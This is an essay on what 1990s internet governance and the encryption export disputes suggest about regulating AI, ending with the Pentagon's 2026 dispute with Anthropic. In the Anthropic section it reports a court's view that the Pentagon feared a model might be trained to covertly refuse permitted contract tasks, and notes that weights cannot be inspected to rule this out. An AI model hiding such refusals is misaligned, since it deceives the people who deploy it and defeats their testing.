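# What the Crypto Wars and Early Internet Governance Teach about Regulating AI Development

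## The claim that the internet grew up unregulated, and how to test it

The internet grew out of research that the United States Defense Department funded in the 1960s and 1970s, and it opened to ordinary commerce in the 1990s. Over the same decades, American officials fought cryptographers, software companies and civil-liberties groups over who could make, use and export strong encryption, a dispute that many people now call the Crypto Wars. Both histories matter again because legislators are deciding which rules, if any, companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) should follow. Many opponents of strict rules argue that governments left the internet alone, that it flourished, and that AI should get the same treatment. They favour light-touch regulation, which leaves an industry to general law and self-regulation, without licences or approval before launch.

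The claim is strongest when it concerns permission. In the United States of the 1990s, a student who wanted to put up a website, release a program or open an online shop did not have to apply to an agency, prove that the product was safe or wait for approval. A drug maker had to do all of that, and a radio station needed a licence to broadcast. The TechRadar column *Everyone is wrong about AI regulation* compares the early web to a fast-growing city where "no one checked who built a business". This freedom mattered because nobody could predict which experiments would succeed, trying one cost little, and an approval stage would have stopped many of them before they reached any users.

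### Packets, keys and weights

The design of the network helped, because inventors could try new uses without anyone rebuilding it. In a packet network, a computer cuts each message into small blocks, labels each with its destination address and sends them separately, and machines along the way pass them on. The internet does this under a pair of rule sets, TCP/IP, whose basic design Vinton Cerf and Robert Kahn published in 1974. The Internet Protocol (IP) sets how addresses work. The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) puts the blocks back in order at the far end and makes the sender resend any that went missing. The machines in the middle need only the address, so they can pass on a block whether it belongs to an email, a film or a new kind of program.

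Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key, a string of bits, can read it. The number of bits is the key length, and each added bit doubles the work of trying every key. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many. In the 1970s academic researchers found a way to scramble a message with one key and unscramble it with another, so strangers could exchange secrets without first meeting to agree on a key. Online shopping and banking came to depend on this method. An encryption program is a file, so anyone who has it can copy it.

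A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability of its time. Its developer trains it on huge amounts of data, using thousands of specialised chips in data centres. Training produces a set of numbers called the model weights, and anyone with a copy of them and enough hardware can run the model. Some developers publish their weights. Others keep them on their own or a cloud company's machines and sell hosted access, which lets customers send requests and receive answers over the network without getting the weights. A frontier model therefore costs a great deal to make but little to copy, and much of the disagreement over which history applies to AI stems from that combination.

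### From Barlow to the AI bills

The most famous statement of the idea is John Perry Barlow's *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* (1996). Barlow, a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, issued it from Davos on 8 February 1996, the day President Bill Clinton signed the Telecommunications Act. He was protesting the act's rules against indecent material online, which he took to mean a $250,000 penalty for swearing on the internet. Barlow told the governments of the industrial world, "You have no sovereignty where we gather." He also denied that they had built cyberspace, calling it "an act of nature" rather than a "public construction project".

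Seventeen months later, the Clinton White House published a more sober version of the argument. *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce* (July 1997) urged governments to adopt "a non-regulatory, market-oriented approach to electronic commerce". It listed the measures the administration feared: taxes and duties, limits on the type of information people could send, government control over technical standards, licensing requirements, and rate regulation of service providers. It argued that technology was changing so quickly that most rules would be obsolete by the time they were enacted. In a memorandum in the *Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents* (1997), Clinton directed the heads of federal agencies to be guided by the same principles.

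The Framework was less hands-off than its reputation suggests. It called for copyright treaties, action against fraud, and access to telephone networks on non-discriminatory terms. It also warned industry that the government might step in if self-regulation failed to protect privacy, especially children's. Its approach to encryption was nearly the opposite of its approach to commerce. It kept export controls, though looser ones than before, and promoted key recovery, which lets authorities obtain the means to decrypt a user's data.

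In the AI debate, people mostly remember the first half of the document. A writer for Lawfare noted that Senator Ted Cruz and former Senator Phil Gramm opened a 2024 op-ed against President Biden's AI policy by praising Clinton's light touch. In September 2025, Cruz, then chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, contrasted the American policy with a European "prior approval" approach that he said "killed the tech industry" there. In the same remarks, which appear in the committee's *We Must Do Both*, he described Clinton's policy as an executive order signed into law, but it was a policy paper with a memorandum attached and bound nobody outside the executive branch.

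Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute has developed the claim most fully. In testimony for the House hearing *AI at a Crossroads*, Thierer (2025) argued that America would not lead the world in digital technology if "50 State Computer Bureaus" or a "California Computer Commission" had licensed computing. He said Congress had let the technology be "born free" and should now do the same for AI.

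By late 2026 the argument had become routine in legislative debate. *White House AI Framework Revives Early Internet Governance Debates*, a GovCIO Media & Research article, described the Trump administration's legislative plan for AI as an echo of early internet policy. Londoño (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, drew on "experience with other digital technologies" to argue for one federal AI statute that overrides state laws. After the November elections, Londoño (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, described incoming members who wanted heavy rules and an administration that could veto them, citing a preference for light regulation.

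### Three claims that travel together

People who tell this story tend to conflate three claims that each need their own evidence: that the government did nothing, that it did not regulate applications, and that its restraint caused the internet's success.

Hardly any informed person claims that the government did nothing, though Barlow came close. A year after the Framework appeared, its drafters conceded that government had helped to finance the early internet, and Thierer's own testimony lists statutes through which Congress shaped the market. The nearest to a serious defence comes from engineers. On a mailing list for internet history, Carpenter (2025), in *The web as wind and whirlwind*, wrote that the internet "has always been an unregulated market", at first because no politician knew it existed. Another member, Greg Skinner, replied that Congress had held hearings on NSFNET, the research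 network that became the internet's backbone. Carpenter granted that Al Gore knew, and pointed to a 1991 computing statute that dealt heavily with networking, but he still held that there was little political interest before 1995 and that the lack of interference had been a boon.

It is mostly true that the United States government did not regulate applications in the 1990s. No agency licensed websites, though general laws, such as those against fraud, still applied to them. Software with strong encryption was a large exception to the stronger claim that anyone could release a program without permission, because a company that wanted to sell it abroad first had to pass a national security review.

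Jovan Kurbalija, the director of DiploFoundation, which trains diplomats in digital policy, disputes the idea that the internet was a separate realm where ordinary law did not apply. In *Thirty Years of Original Sin of Digital and AI Governance*, published by CircleID, he calls Barlow's declaration "a foundational myth", because every message is a physical event in some country's territory. He sides with the American judge Frank Easterbrook, who argued in 1996 that the internet, like the horse, did not need its own body of law. Easterbrook's argument supports Kurbalija's point that the internet is not exempt from existing law, but it also gives little support to people who want a new statute for each new technology.

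The claim that light regulation caused America's success matters most politically, and it is the hardest to establish. R Street Institute's *Winning the AI Future* reports that 18 of the 25 largest digital companies are American, that the United States has 75 per cent of the world's "unicorns" (private start-ups worth over a billion dollars) by value against Europe's 3 per cent, and that its digital economy produced over $4 trillion in 2022. The paper calls these outcomes the "byproduct" of policy choices in the 1990s. But the figures show only that America did better, and America and Europe differed in several ways besides regulation. Cruz noted that the two economies were about the same size in 1993 and that the American one is now over 50 per cent larger, but he also named the shale boom as a second cause.

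A more awkward problem with the European comparison is that Europe seems to have taken a light touch too. The Daily Journal's *As lawyers and lawmakers tackle AI, the 1990s loom large* (2024) reports that most experts agree that a light touch was crucial, and also that governments around the world largely copied it. If they did, it cannot explain why one country pulled ahead. The European Union's Electronic Commerce Directive of 2000 forbade member states to require prior authorisation for online services. Europe did regulate more heavily later, and in neighbouring fields such as privacy, but "prior approval" is a poor description of how European websites got started.

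None of this refutes the causal claim. Cheap experiments are a plausible mechanism for it, and people who were there believe it. Larry Sonsini, a lawyer who advised Google and Netscape, told the Daily Journal that the forgiving environment had been necessary. The legal scholar Eric Goldman offered an opposite case, digital audio tape, which he thinks faded because rules arrived so early that nobody wanted anything to do with it. But the claim lacks a comparison in which regulation varied and other conditions stayed the same. Carpenter asked his list what would have happened if the Clinton administration had never pursued its commercialisation project, and no experiment could answer him.

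"Success" also needs qualifying. Sonsini listed disinformation and children's dependence on their phones among the unintended consequences of permissive rules. Carpenter praised political neglect but thought the unregulated market had ended in near-monopolies, from cloud hosting to search. In *Spam Policy and the Myth of the Ungovernable Internet*, Rebecca Coyne (2026) goes further, arguing that talk of an ungovernable internet hampered action on problems that lawmakers might have reduced, and that an "ostensibly hands-off approach actually privileged industry interests" over those of users.

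### RAND's comparison, and the case against analogies

The internet is only one of the precedents proposed for governing AI. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the policy research organisation RAND, compares AI with four technologies whose governance models influential people were already proposing to borrow. Michael Vermeer rated the four on the characteristics he thought mattered most.

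| Characteristic (ratings by Vermeer) | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption products | Genetic engineering (as of 1975) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Both civilian and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| High barriers to competing in development | Yes | Decreasing over time | No | No |
| Physical assets that governments can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

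Vermeer concluded that the right governance model depends on what AI turns out to be. If it poses serious risks of broad harm, needs great resources and relies on physical assets that governments can monitor, something like the international regime for nuclear technology may suit it. If it poses minimal risks, the internet model may be enough. If it is both dangerous and easy to develop, he looked to genetic engineering, where scientists in the 1970s voluntarily paused some experiments and then agreed on safety guidelines. He saw encryption as a cautionary example and warned policymakers against any scheme that depends heavily on controlling the spread of software or model weights.

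Vermeer thought the internet might be the best example of a partnership led by the private sector, with the government as "funder-facilitator" and businesses free to experiment. But he would use that model again only for a technology that poses no overt risk to human safety or national security. The internet posed none at its inception, he wrote, while people have associated AI with such risks from the start. An advocate of light regulation therefore has to argue that AI's risks are small, or explain how the internet's norms of openness would contain large ones. Frontier models also don't fit neatly into any of his categories, because they have the high barriers and controllable hardware of nuclear technology but can be copied as easily as an encryption program.

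One objection to using precedents at all is that any two technologies are alike in some respects, so people can choose the precedent that supports the policy they already wanted. Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, the signatories of a statement that Mozilla published in 2023 called for openness, and others wanted a moratorium. There are also very few precedents, and the world has changed since. Vermeer himself quotes the scholar Matthijs Maas as saying that "half the lessons from history are wrong, but we don't know which half".

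This is a good objection to arguments like "AI is like the internet, so govern it like the internet". It has less force against the more modest method of finding out how a particular measure worked or failed, then checking whether the same conditions hold for AI. A failed attempt to stop people copying a program is informative about copying, even if AI differs from encryption in many other ways. Legislators already argue from the 1990s, so without this work they would be relying on a precedent nobody had examined. The method still depends on judgment about which conditions mattered, and historians cannot test that judgment by rerunning the decade.

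### Four questions for each case

**What was controlled?** A rule can apply to an object, a piece of knowledge, a service or a company's conduct, and a measure that works on goods shipped through a port may not work on a file. For AI, a rule could apply to things such as chips, model weights, hosted access or the developers themselves, and a precedent that fits one may not fit another.

**What gave the government leverage?** Sometimes the government was paying and could write conditions into the contract. Sometimes it controlled a choke point, a scarce input or position that users of a technology cannot avoid, and could set terms for its use. Without either, it had to rely on people's willingness to obey and its ability to catch those who did not. An analogy to AI fails if the old measure depended on a kind of leverage that nobody has over AI.

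**Could people copy the product or get it elsewhere?** In export control, "foreign availability" means that an equivalent product is available outside the controlling country. If one is, a restriction mainly makes domestic sellers lose customers. If none exists yet, the restriction may delay access, and it is useful to know for how long.

**What did the measure achieve, and what burdens did it impose?** The test is whether the behaviour officials cared about changed, not how many licences they refused or cases they won. The burdens often fall on people the measure did not target.

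Coyne's history of spam shows how to apply these questions. By 2003, 36 American states had their own laws against unsolicited commercial email, and two of them, California and Delaware, required the recipient's consent in advance. Congress then passed the CAN-SPAM Act, which displaced most of those laws. The Act regulated conduct by banning deceptive subject lines and requiring senders to let recipients opt out. The government had little leverage over spammers, because Congress told the Federal Trade Commission to sue violators but gave it no extra money or staff, and gave ordinary recipients no right to sue. Spammers could also operate from abroad, and the internet provider AOL saw a 10 per cent rise in spam from overseas. The technology company MX Logic reported that 97 per cent of spam in 2004 broke the new law. That is one firm's count, though Coyne cites no contrary evidence. The Act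 also ended most of the state experiments, some of which might have worked better.

Regulators would start from a much stronger position against the companies that train frontier models than they had against spammers. Spammers were numerous, hard to trace and quick to hijack other people's computers, whereas these companies are few and large and need data centres that are hard to hide. Regulators would keep this advantage at least until someone copies the models' weights.

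## Government contracts: ARPANET, NSFNET and the domain name system

For roughly its first 25 years, the network that became the internet ran largely on American public money. The officials who spent it decided who could connect, which software the connected computers had to run and what people could send over the lines. They needed no licensing law because they wrote their rules into grants and contracts, which a university or company could turn down if it disliked the terms.

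### ARPA's terms

In 1969 the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), the part of the Defense Department that pays for speculative research, began building ARPANET, a packet network for the scientists it funded. ARPA paid for the lines, the machines that passed packets along, and most of the research computers the network connected. Several of the scientists who ran those computers did not want to join, because outsiders would use up time on their machines. They joined after Lawrence Roberts, who managed the project, told them, by his later account, that they had to take part and that ARPA would buy them no new computers until they had used up the capacity available on the network.

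The Mansfield Amendment, which Senator Mike Mansfield added to the defence authorisation act for 1970, barred the Department of Defense from paying for research without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". ARPANET survived because ARPA could defend it as a cheaper way to share expensive computers and as a test of technology for military communications. Some other projects lost their funding, and the National Science Foundation (NSF), the civilian agency for basic research, took over part of the work. Congress softened the wording a year later, but in the mid-1970s ARPA's director, George Heilmeier, was still pressing researchers in artificial intelligence to explain what their work would do for the armed forces. Research budgets were tight in those years anyway, so it is hard to say how much of the shift came from the amendment.

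Military ownership also limited who could connect. A site needed a government sponsor and roughly $100,000 a year, and by 1979 only about 15 of the country's roughly 120 university computer science departments were on the network. Users could send only traffic that served official government business. In May 1978 a salesman at Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer maker, sent an advertisement to several hundred ARPANET users. The officer who managed the network called it "a flagrant violation" and promised action to stop it happening again. Unlike the Federal Trade Commission when it faced spammers in 2003, he knew every user's employer, and his agency could disconnect that employer from the network.

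### The deadline of 1 January 1983

ARPANET's original software, the Network Control Program (NCP), worked only inside a single network. As Cerf recounts in *A Brief History of the Internet & Related Networks*, ARPA started a project in 1973 to link packet networks of different kinds, which produced TCP/IP. The new protocols were ready by 1981, but few sites had reason to convert quickly. Converting meant replacing part of each computer's operating system, and a site that converted early gained little until the others followed.

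The Defense Department dealt with this problem by setting a date. Leiner, Cerf and colleagues (1999), in *A Brief History of the Internet*, written by several of the network's builders, say that the department adopted TCP/IP as a standard in 1980. Internet Society (2016) dates the official declaration to March 1982 and says it came with a warning that any computer still running NCP after the changeover would lose access to ARPANET. The *NCP/TCP transition plan*, published in November 1981 by Jon Postel, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California who handled much of the network's technical record-keeping, had already set the goal of a complete switch by 1 January 1983. Each organisation had to convert its own machines, starting by January 1982, and relay computers would translate between the old and new software during the transition.

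Many sites did not believe that the deadline for converting from NCP to TCP was firm. The network's managers switched off NCP traffic for a day in mid-1982 and for two days that autumn, which cut off everyone who had not converted. *Arpanet Protocol Thread* reproduces a notice to users at one site, written shortly before the deadline, that described the conversion as "far from complete at all sites". That site had TCP running on one type of computer, was waiting to install it on another, and did not know when the software for a third would be usable. Late sites could ask for more time, and according to Offenburg University the managers usually gave them until spring and then cut them off without further warning. In October 1983 the Defense Department split the network and moved 68 of its 113 nodes to a separate military network, MILNET. According to Leiner and colleagues, the changeover to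 TCP made the split possible.

ARPA also made compliance cheaper. It had paid the engineering firm Bolt Beranek and Newman to write TCP/IP for the Unix operating system, and it paid the University of California, Berkeley, to build the protocols into its version of Unix, which many computer science departments already used. Those departments got TCP/IP by default with the Berkeley release of August 1983. ARPA set aside about $20 million more to help computer manufacturers write versions for their own products. Leiner and colleagues consider the Berkeley work one of the main reasons the internet spread so widely.

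The ARPANET's switch to TCP/IP was a clear success for a technical mandate, but the conditions were unusual. ARPA owned the network and controlled access to it, and its contractors had no equivalent network to move to. Only a few hundred computers had to change, and managers could see which ones had not. Copying undermines many controls on software, but here it helped the government because officials wanted the program to spread. The work fell to staff at the sites, who spent months on a conversion that most of them had not asked for.

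### NSFNET and the ban on commercial traffic

In the mid-1980s NSF decided to build its own network, at first to give researchers access to new supercomputer centres. Dennis Jennings, an Irish computer scientist who led the programme in 1985, required the network to use TCP/IP, although many governments then preferred a rival family of protocols called OSI. NSF also allowed a much wider range of people to connect than ARPA did. A university that took NSF money for a connection had to open it to all qualified users on campus, whatever their subject, so historians and librarians who could never have found a military sponsor got online. Leiner and colleagues estimate that NSF spent about $200 million on the network between 1986 and 1995.

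In 1987 NSF chose Merit, a consortium of Michigan universities, to run a faster backbone (the long-distance lines that join regional networks) with IBM and the telephone company MCI. Some of the contract money paid for teaching people to use the network. According to Living Internet's *NSFNET*, Ed Krol wrote *Hitchhiker's Guide to the Internet*, one of the first surveys of the network, as part of the contract.

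NSF's acceptable use policy limited the backbone to open research and education, and companies could use it only when their staff were doing that kind of research. The policy allowed announcements of new products for researchers but prohibited advertising and most profit-making activity. It was hard to enforce because a packet contains an address but no record of why it was sent. NSF relied mainly on the regional networks to enforce the policy among their own customers.

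NSF's ban on commercial traffic applied only to the national backbone. Leiner and colleagues explain that NSF encouraged the regional networks to find commercial customers to spread their costs, but refused to carry those customers' traffic across the country. Companies that wanted long-distance service therefore had to buy it elsewhere, as NSF intended. New firms such as PSINet and UUNET built national networks to meet the demand, and in 1991 three commercial networks set up an exchange where they could pass traffic to one another without using NSF's lines. The ban thus created a market for the private carriers that would replace the government's backbone.

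In 1990 Merit, IBM and MCI formed a non-profit company, ANS, to run the NSFNET backbone, and in 1991 ANS set up a commercial subsidiary that sold access over the same facilities. Competitors complained that a public contract had given one group a private advantage. A House subcommittee held a hearing in March 1992, and NSF's inspector general later criticised the agency for documenting its decisions poorly. It was also unclear whether NSF could lawfully support a network that carried much commercial traffic. Congress settled the question in October 1992 by amending NSF's governing statute to let it support networks used "substantially for purposes in addition to research and education" as long as the extra uses made the networks better for research.

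NSF closed its backbone on 30 April 1995. It had arranged for four exchange points, near San Francisco, Chicago, New York and Washington, where private carriers could hand traffic to each other. It also paid for a service to keep the carriers' routing information consistent. It gave the regional networks subsidies, which shrank each year, to buy long-distance service from carriers that connected to the main exchange points. Once those subsidies ran out, NSF had no contract through which to make demands of the carriers.

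### What the handover left out

The legal scholars Jay Kesan and Rajiv Shah argued in 2001 that NSF, in giving up control of the backbone, had favoured the companies already running it, made important decisions out of public view, and set no lasting rules on how carriers should connect with one another. Events soon after the handover support the last point. In 1997 UUNET, by then one of the largest carriers, stopped exchanging traffic free of charge with many smaller networks and asked them to pay as customers. No regulator could object, because no rule covered the subject.

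The public also lost access to most data on the network's traffic. While NSF paid for the backbone, Merit published monthly traffic figures. After April 1995 each carrier kept its own figures and mostly treated them as trade secrets, so researchers had to guess how fast the internet was growing. A reporting requirement in the transition agreements would have cost very little.

The backbone market did not become a monopoly, partly because of ordinary competition law. When WorldCom, UUNET's owner, bought MCI in 1998, American and European authorities made MCI sell its internet business first, and in 2000 they moved to block WorldCom's purchase of Sprint. Capacity grew quickly and prices fell. The terms of the 1995 handover are also hard to blame for the concentration in search and cloud hosting that Carpenter and others complain of today, since a rule about connecting backbones would not have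 affected either market. The critics' case is good on measurement and interconnection but weak when they trace most of the modern internet's faults to NSF.

### Names and numbers

The government kept control of the domain name system for two more decades. The system translates names such as example.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. The root, at the top of the system, is a short master list that shows where to find the records for .com, .org and every other ending. In 1998 thirteen sets of servers around the world published that list, and twelve of them copied it from the one run by Network Solutions, a Virginia company.

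Network Solutions owed its position to a cooperative agreement with NSF that took effect in January 1993. At first NSF paid it to register names, and registration was free to the public. As demand grew with the web, NSF amended the agreement in September 1995 to let the company charge $50 a year for each name. That turned a clerical contract into a monopoly on a product that businesses were starting to want. The defence contractor SAIC had bought Network Solutions earlier that year for under $5 million, and in March 2000 VeriSign agreed to buy it for about $21 billion in shares. Nobody at NSF in 1993 could have known what .com names would be worth, but the agreement could have included terms for what would happen if they became valuable.

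Postel assigned blocks of addresses and oversaw policy for the root under a Defense Department contract with his university. On 28 January 1998 he asked the operators of eight of the twelve servers that copied the root list to take it from his computer instead of Network Solutions', and all eight did. Internet users noticed nothing because he left the list unchanged, but for several days he controlled most of the root with no authority beyond the trust of some colleagues. Ira Magaziner, the Clinton adviser behind the Framework for Global Electronic Commerce, complained to Postel and his university, and Postel switched the servers back and called the episode a test.

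On 30 January, two days after Postel's email, the Commerce Department published a proposal for the system's future, known as the Green Paper, which it had been preparing for months. Critics abroad disliked how much of the detail Washington proposed to settle by itself, and a revised policy statement in June, the White Paper, left more to a new private non-profit body that internet users and companies would organise. That body, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), was founded in California in September 1998, and Commerce signed an agreement with it that November. Commerce had already amended its agreement with Network Solutions to bar the company from changing the root without the department's written approval. The amendment also let rival firms sell .com names, and prices to the public fell once they did.

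For the next 18 years, American oversight consisted mostly of routine approvals. The clearest case of political pressure came in August 2005, when a Commerce official asked ICANN to delay approving .xxx, a domain ending for pornography sites, after the department received thousands of letters against it. ICANN's board rejected the application in 2006 and again in 2007, then approved it in 2011. Other governments also objected, so the official's request alone may not have decided the matter.

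In March 2014 the Commerce Department announced that it would let its last contract with ICANN lapse, provided that ICANN produced a plan that kept the system secure and open and did not hand control to governments. Senator Cruz, who later cited Clinton's light-touch approach as the model for AI, led the opposition in Congress. Four states sued to stop the transfer, but a federal judge in Texas refused to block it, and the contract expired on 30 September 2016. The change made no visible difference to users. Commerce still has a cooperative agreement with VeriSign, descended from the 1993 agreement, that limits what the company can charge for .com names.

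Officials thus kept contract conditions on the domain name system for years but dropped them on the backbone almost at once. The results mildly favour keeping them, since the Commerce Department used its contract to break up a monopoly on selling domain names that an earlier contract had created. The comparison is loose, because several carriers can run competing backbones but everyone needs the same root list, and an operator with no rivals needs more oversight.

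### The government as a customer for AI models

No federal agency funds frontier AI the way ARPA and NSF funded the network. Private investors and customers pay for the models, and the government buys access to them as other large organisations do. In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI to bring their models into military work. The General Services Administration, the civilian government's purchasing office, arranged for agencies to get products from several of the same companies for a dollar or less. A buyer that pays a dollar has little leverage, and the companies presumably offered that price because they wanted the government's business later.

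Agencies do impose rules on what they buy. A White House budget office memorandum of April 2025 requires them to avoid dependence on a single supplier and to stop suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent. Another, from December 2025, carries out President Trump's order against "woke AI". It requires companies that sell language models to agencies to commit to truthfulness and ideological neutrality and to supply documentation about the model and its acceptable uses. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every military contract for AI services permit "any lawful use".

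These rules apply to the product the government receives, so a company can meet them without changing what it sells to anyone else. Anthropic already makes separate models, called Claude Gov, for national security customers. TCP/IP was different because a university that installed it for ARPA then used it for everything.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In the most important test so far of government purchasing power over AI, the supplier set the conditions. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the case in detail. Military and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, under a usage policy that banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon accepted those limits when it gave the company a top-secret clearance, after 18 months of vetting,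 and again when it signed the July 2025 agreement. That autumn it asked Anthropic to remove all limits. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

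On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it did not, he warned, he would either label it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it, to force Anthropic to provide Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On the 27th President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any commercial business with Anthropic. The formal label followed in early March, under a power Congress had created in 2010 to guard against sabotage by adversaries.

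The Pentagon could have bought from another company, and Judge Rita Lin noted that nobody disputed its right to do so. It instead used a rarely invoked supply chain law rather than winding down its relationship with Anthropic through ordinary procurement, as the Yale law blog Notice & Comment pointed out. The Pentagon relied on two such laws in all, and Anthropic had to challenge them in two courts, which have since disagreed.

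| | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the label | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026: the label, the order to all agencies and the ban on contractors were unlawful | 25 September 2026: the label was lawful, by two votes to one |
| Practical effect | Civilian agencies may use Claude, and defence contractors may use it in unrelated work | The Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work |

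The courts differed partly over how far to trust the Pentagon's account of the danger. In its main memorandum, the Pentagon described Claude as a "black box controlled by a hostile party" that Anthropic could disable or alter in the middle of an operation. Judge Lin found no evidence for this. Anthropic cannot see the military's prompts or change a model after delivery, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models of its kind. She concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising them in public. She gave weight to an email that the official who wrote the memorandum sent Amodei the day after the formal decision, saying they were "very close" to a deal.

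The appeals court was more deferential. In April, the same three judges had refused to suspend the label while they considered the case (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military purchases during a war (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In the September ruling, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude not to perform tasks the contract allowed (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

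That fear concerns how a company trains a model before delivery, so proof that the company cannot reach the model afterwards does not answer it. Nobody can yet inspect a model's weights and rule out a hidden tendency to refuse certain work. But the Pentagon tests each model before using it, and Judge Lin observed that the record contained no explanation of why such testing would fail. The fear would also apply to every other supplier, so using it to exclude Anthropic requires a reason particular to Anthropic. The candidates are its two limits and its public argument for them.

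The Pentagon's underlying position is defensible. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), written for the America First Policy Institute, argues that the San Francisco decision gave too little weight to the uncertainty commanders face when a supplier of critical technology keeps control over lawful military uses. An army would not accept a rifle whose maker could veto particular battles. Anthropic's limits were weaker than that, because they were contract terms it had no technical means to enforce. But one of the Pentagon's complaints was that Anthropic's leaders had suggested, in a December meeting, that officials could call the company to ask for exceptions, and a general might well find that intolerable. These are good reasons to choose another supplier, but they do much less to justify banning unrelated business between Anthropic and thousands of contractors.

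The legal position was still unsettled in late November. The day after Judge Lin's ruling, Axios reported in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) that the government would probably appeal. According to the OECD's *Pentagon Maintains Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk Despite Legal Ruling* (2026), the Pentagon kept treating Anthropic as a supply chain risk after the August decision. Anthropic petitioned for a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the September ruling exposes any American company to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicts that the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

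### How much a customer can demand

The Pentagon resorted to a label because cancelling its contract with Anthropic was a small threat. The agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year. In February 2026, the month of the ultimatum, Anthropic announced that its revenue was running at $14 billion a year, so the contract came to less than one per cent of that. OpenAI, whose agreement had the same ceiling, had passed $20 billion a year by the end of 2025. NSF had shaped the American internet with about $200 million over nine years, but the Pentagon could not get two clauses removed from a contract by offering one company the same amount.

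Even total federal spending on AI looks small compared with developers' private sales. Researchers at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, found that federal AI-related contracts had a potential value of about $4.6 billion in the year to August 2023, nearly all of it for defence. That figure assumes agencies take up every option, and it covers many kinds of AI besides frontier models. It has surely grown since, but a single developer now sells several times as much in a year, mostly to private customers.

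The wider ban was a much bigger threat. Anthropic told the court that, if it stood in full, it could cut the company's 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", and more than a hundred business customers contacted it to ask what the label meant for them. Almost all of that money came not from the government but from companies that also sell to the military and could not afford to lose that work. The government's purchases of everything else, from aircraft to office software, give it a choke point of a kind, but Judge Lin held that Hegseth had no authority to use it this way. The Washington ruling in the Pentagon's favor rests on the 2018 act and leaves her decision on the contractor ban in place.

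Each side had alternatives that the other could not block. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, and OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the break. Anthropic could still sell to the rest of the market. The Pentagon got models without Anthropic's two limits, which it could have done just by changing suppliers, while Anthropic kept its limits and lost the defence work. The burdens also fell on other companies. Trade associations for government contractors told the court that contracts had been terminated, partnerships had been frozen, and firms had had to rebuild products that contained Claude.

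In this case, the government used its purchasing power to remove a developer's restrictions, much as ARPA and NSF had used theirs to spread a protocol. A future administration could instead use it to make AI safer, by buying only from companies that test their models for dangerous capabilities and report serious failures. Companies that want the business might agree, and some already do such tests. But a company that found the terms too costly could refuse them and lose only one per cent of its revenue.

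The government can still offer things that other customers' money cannot replace, such as security clearances and classified work. Its officials have also begun to discuss stronger tools. Stan (2026) reports in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* that in October the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, ruled out Anthropic's return and agreed that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line. He cited the old limits on encryption as a precedent and said the government had put Anthropic under such controls within two hours when the company refused to withdraw a model.

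## Telephone rules that opened the way for internet providers

The Defense Department and NSF could set conditions because they were paying. Most households that went online in the 1990s used telephone lines owned by private companies, over which the government's leverage came from telephone law. The Communications Act of 1934 made telephone companies common carriers, which had to serve all customers on published and equal terms. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) could strike down interstate terms it found unreasonable. Between 1956 and 1988, an antitrust settlement and a series of FCC decisions stopped telephone companies from controlling the businesses that used their wires. The same decisions left those businesses almost free of telephone regulation.

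### The 1956 decree

In the 1950s the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) and its subsidiaries, known as the Bell System, controlled 98 per cent of the country's long-distance telephone facilities and 85 per cent of its local ones. Its manufacturing arm, Western Electric, made over 90 per cent of telephone equipment. The Justice Department had sued in 1949 to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split it into three competing firms. The Defense Department, which considered Bell vital to its work, lobbied against a break-up, and in January 1956 the Justice Department and AT&T settled the case with a consent decree. AT&T kept Western Electric but had to license all its existing patents free of charge and stay out of every business except telecommunications.

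The ban on other businesses kept AT&T, the country's largest company, from selling computer services. It also helps explain why so many universities already had Unix when ARPA used it to spread TCP/IP. AT&T's researchers began writing Unix in 1969, and because the company could not readily sell software, it licensed the system to universities for a very low fee.

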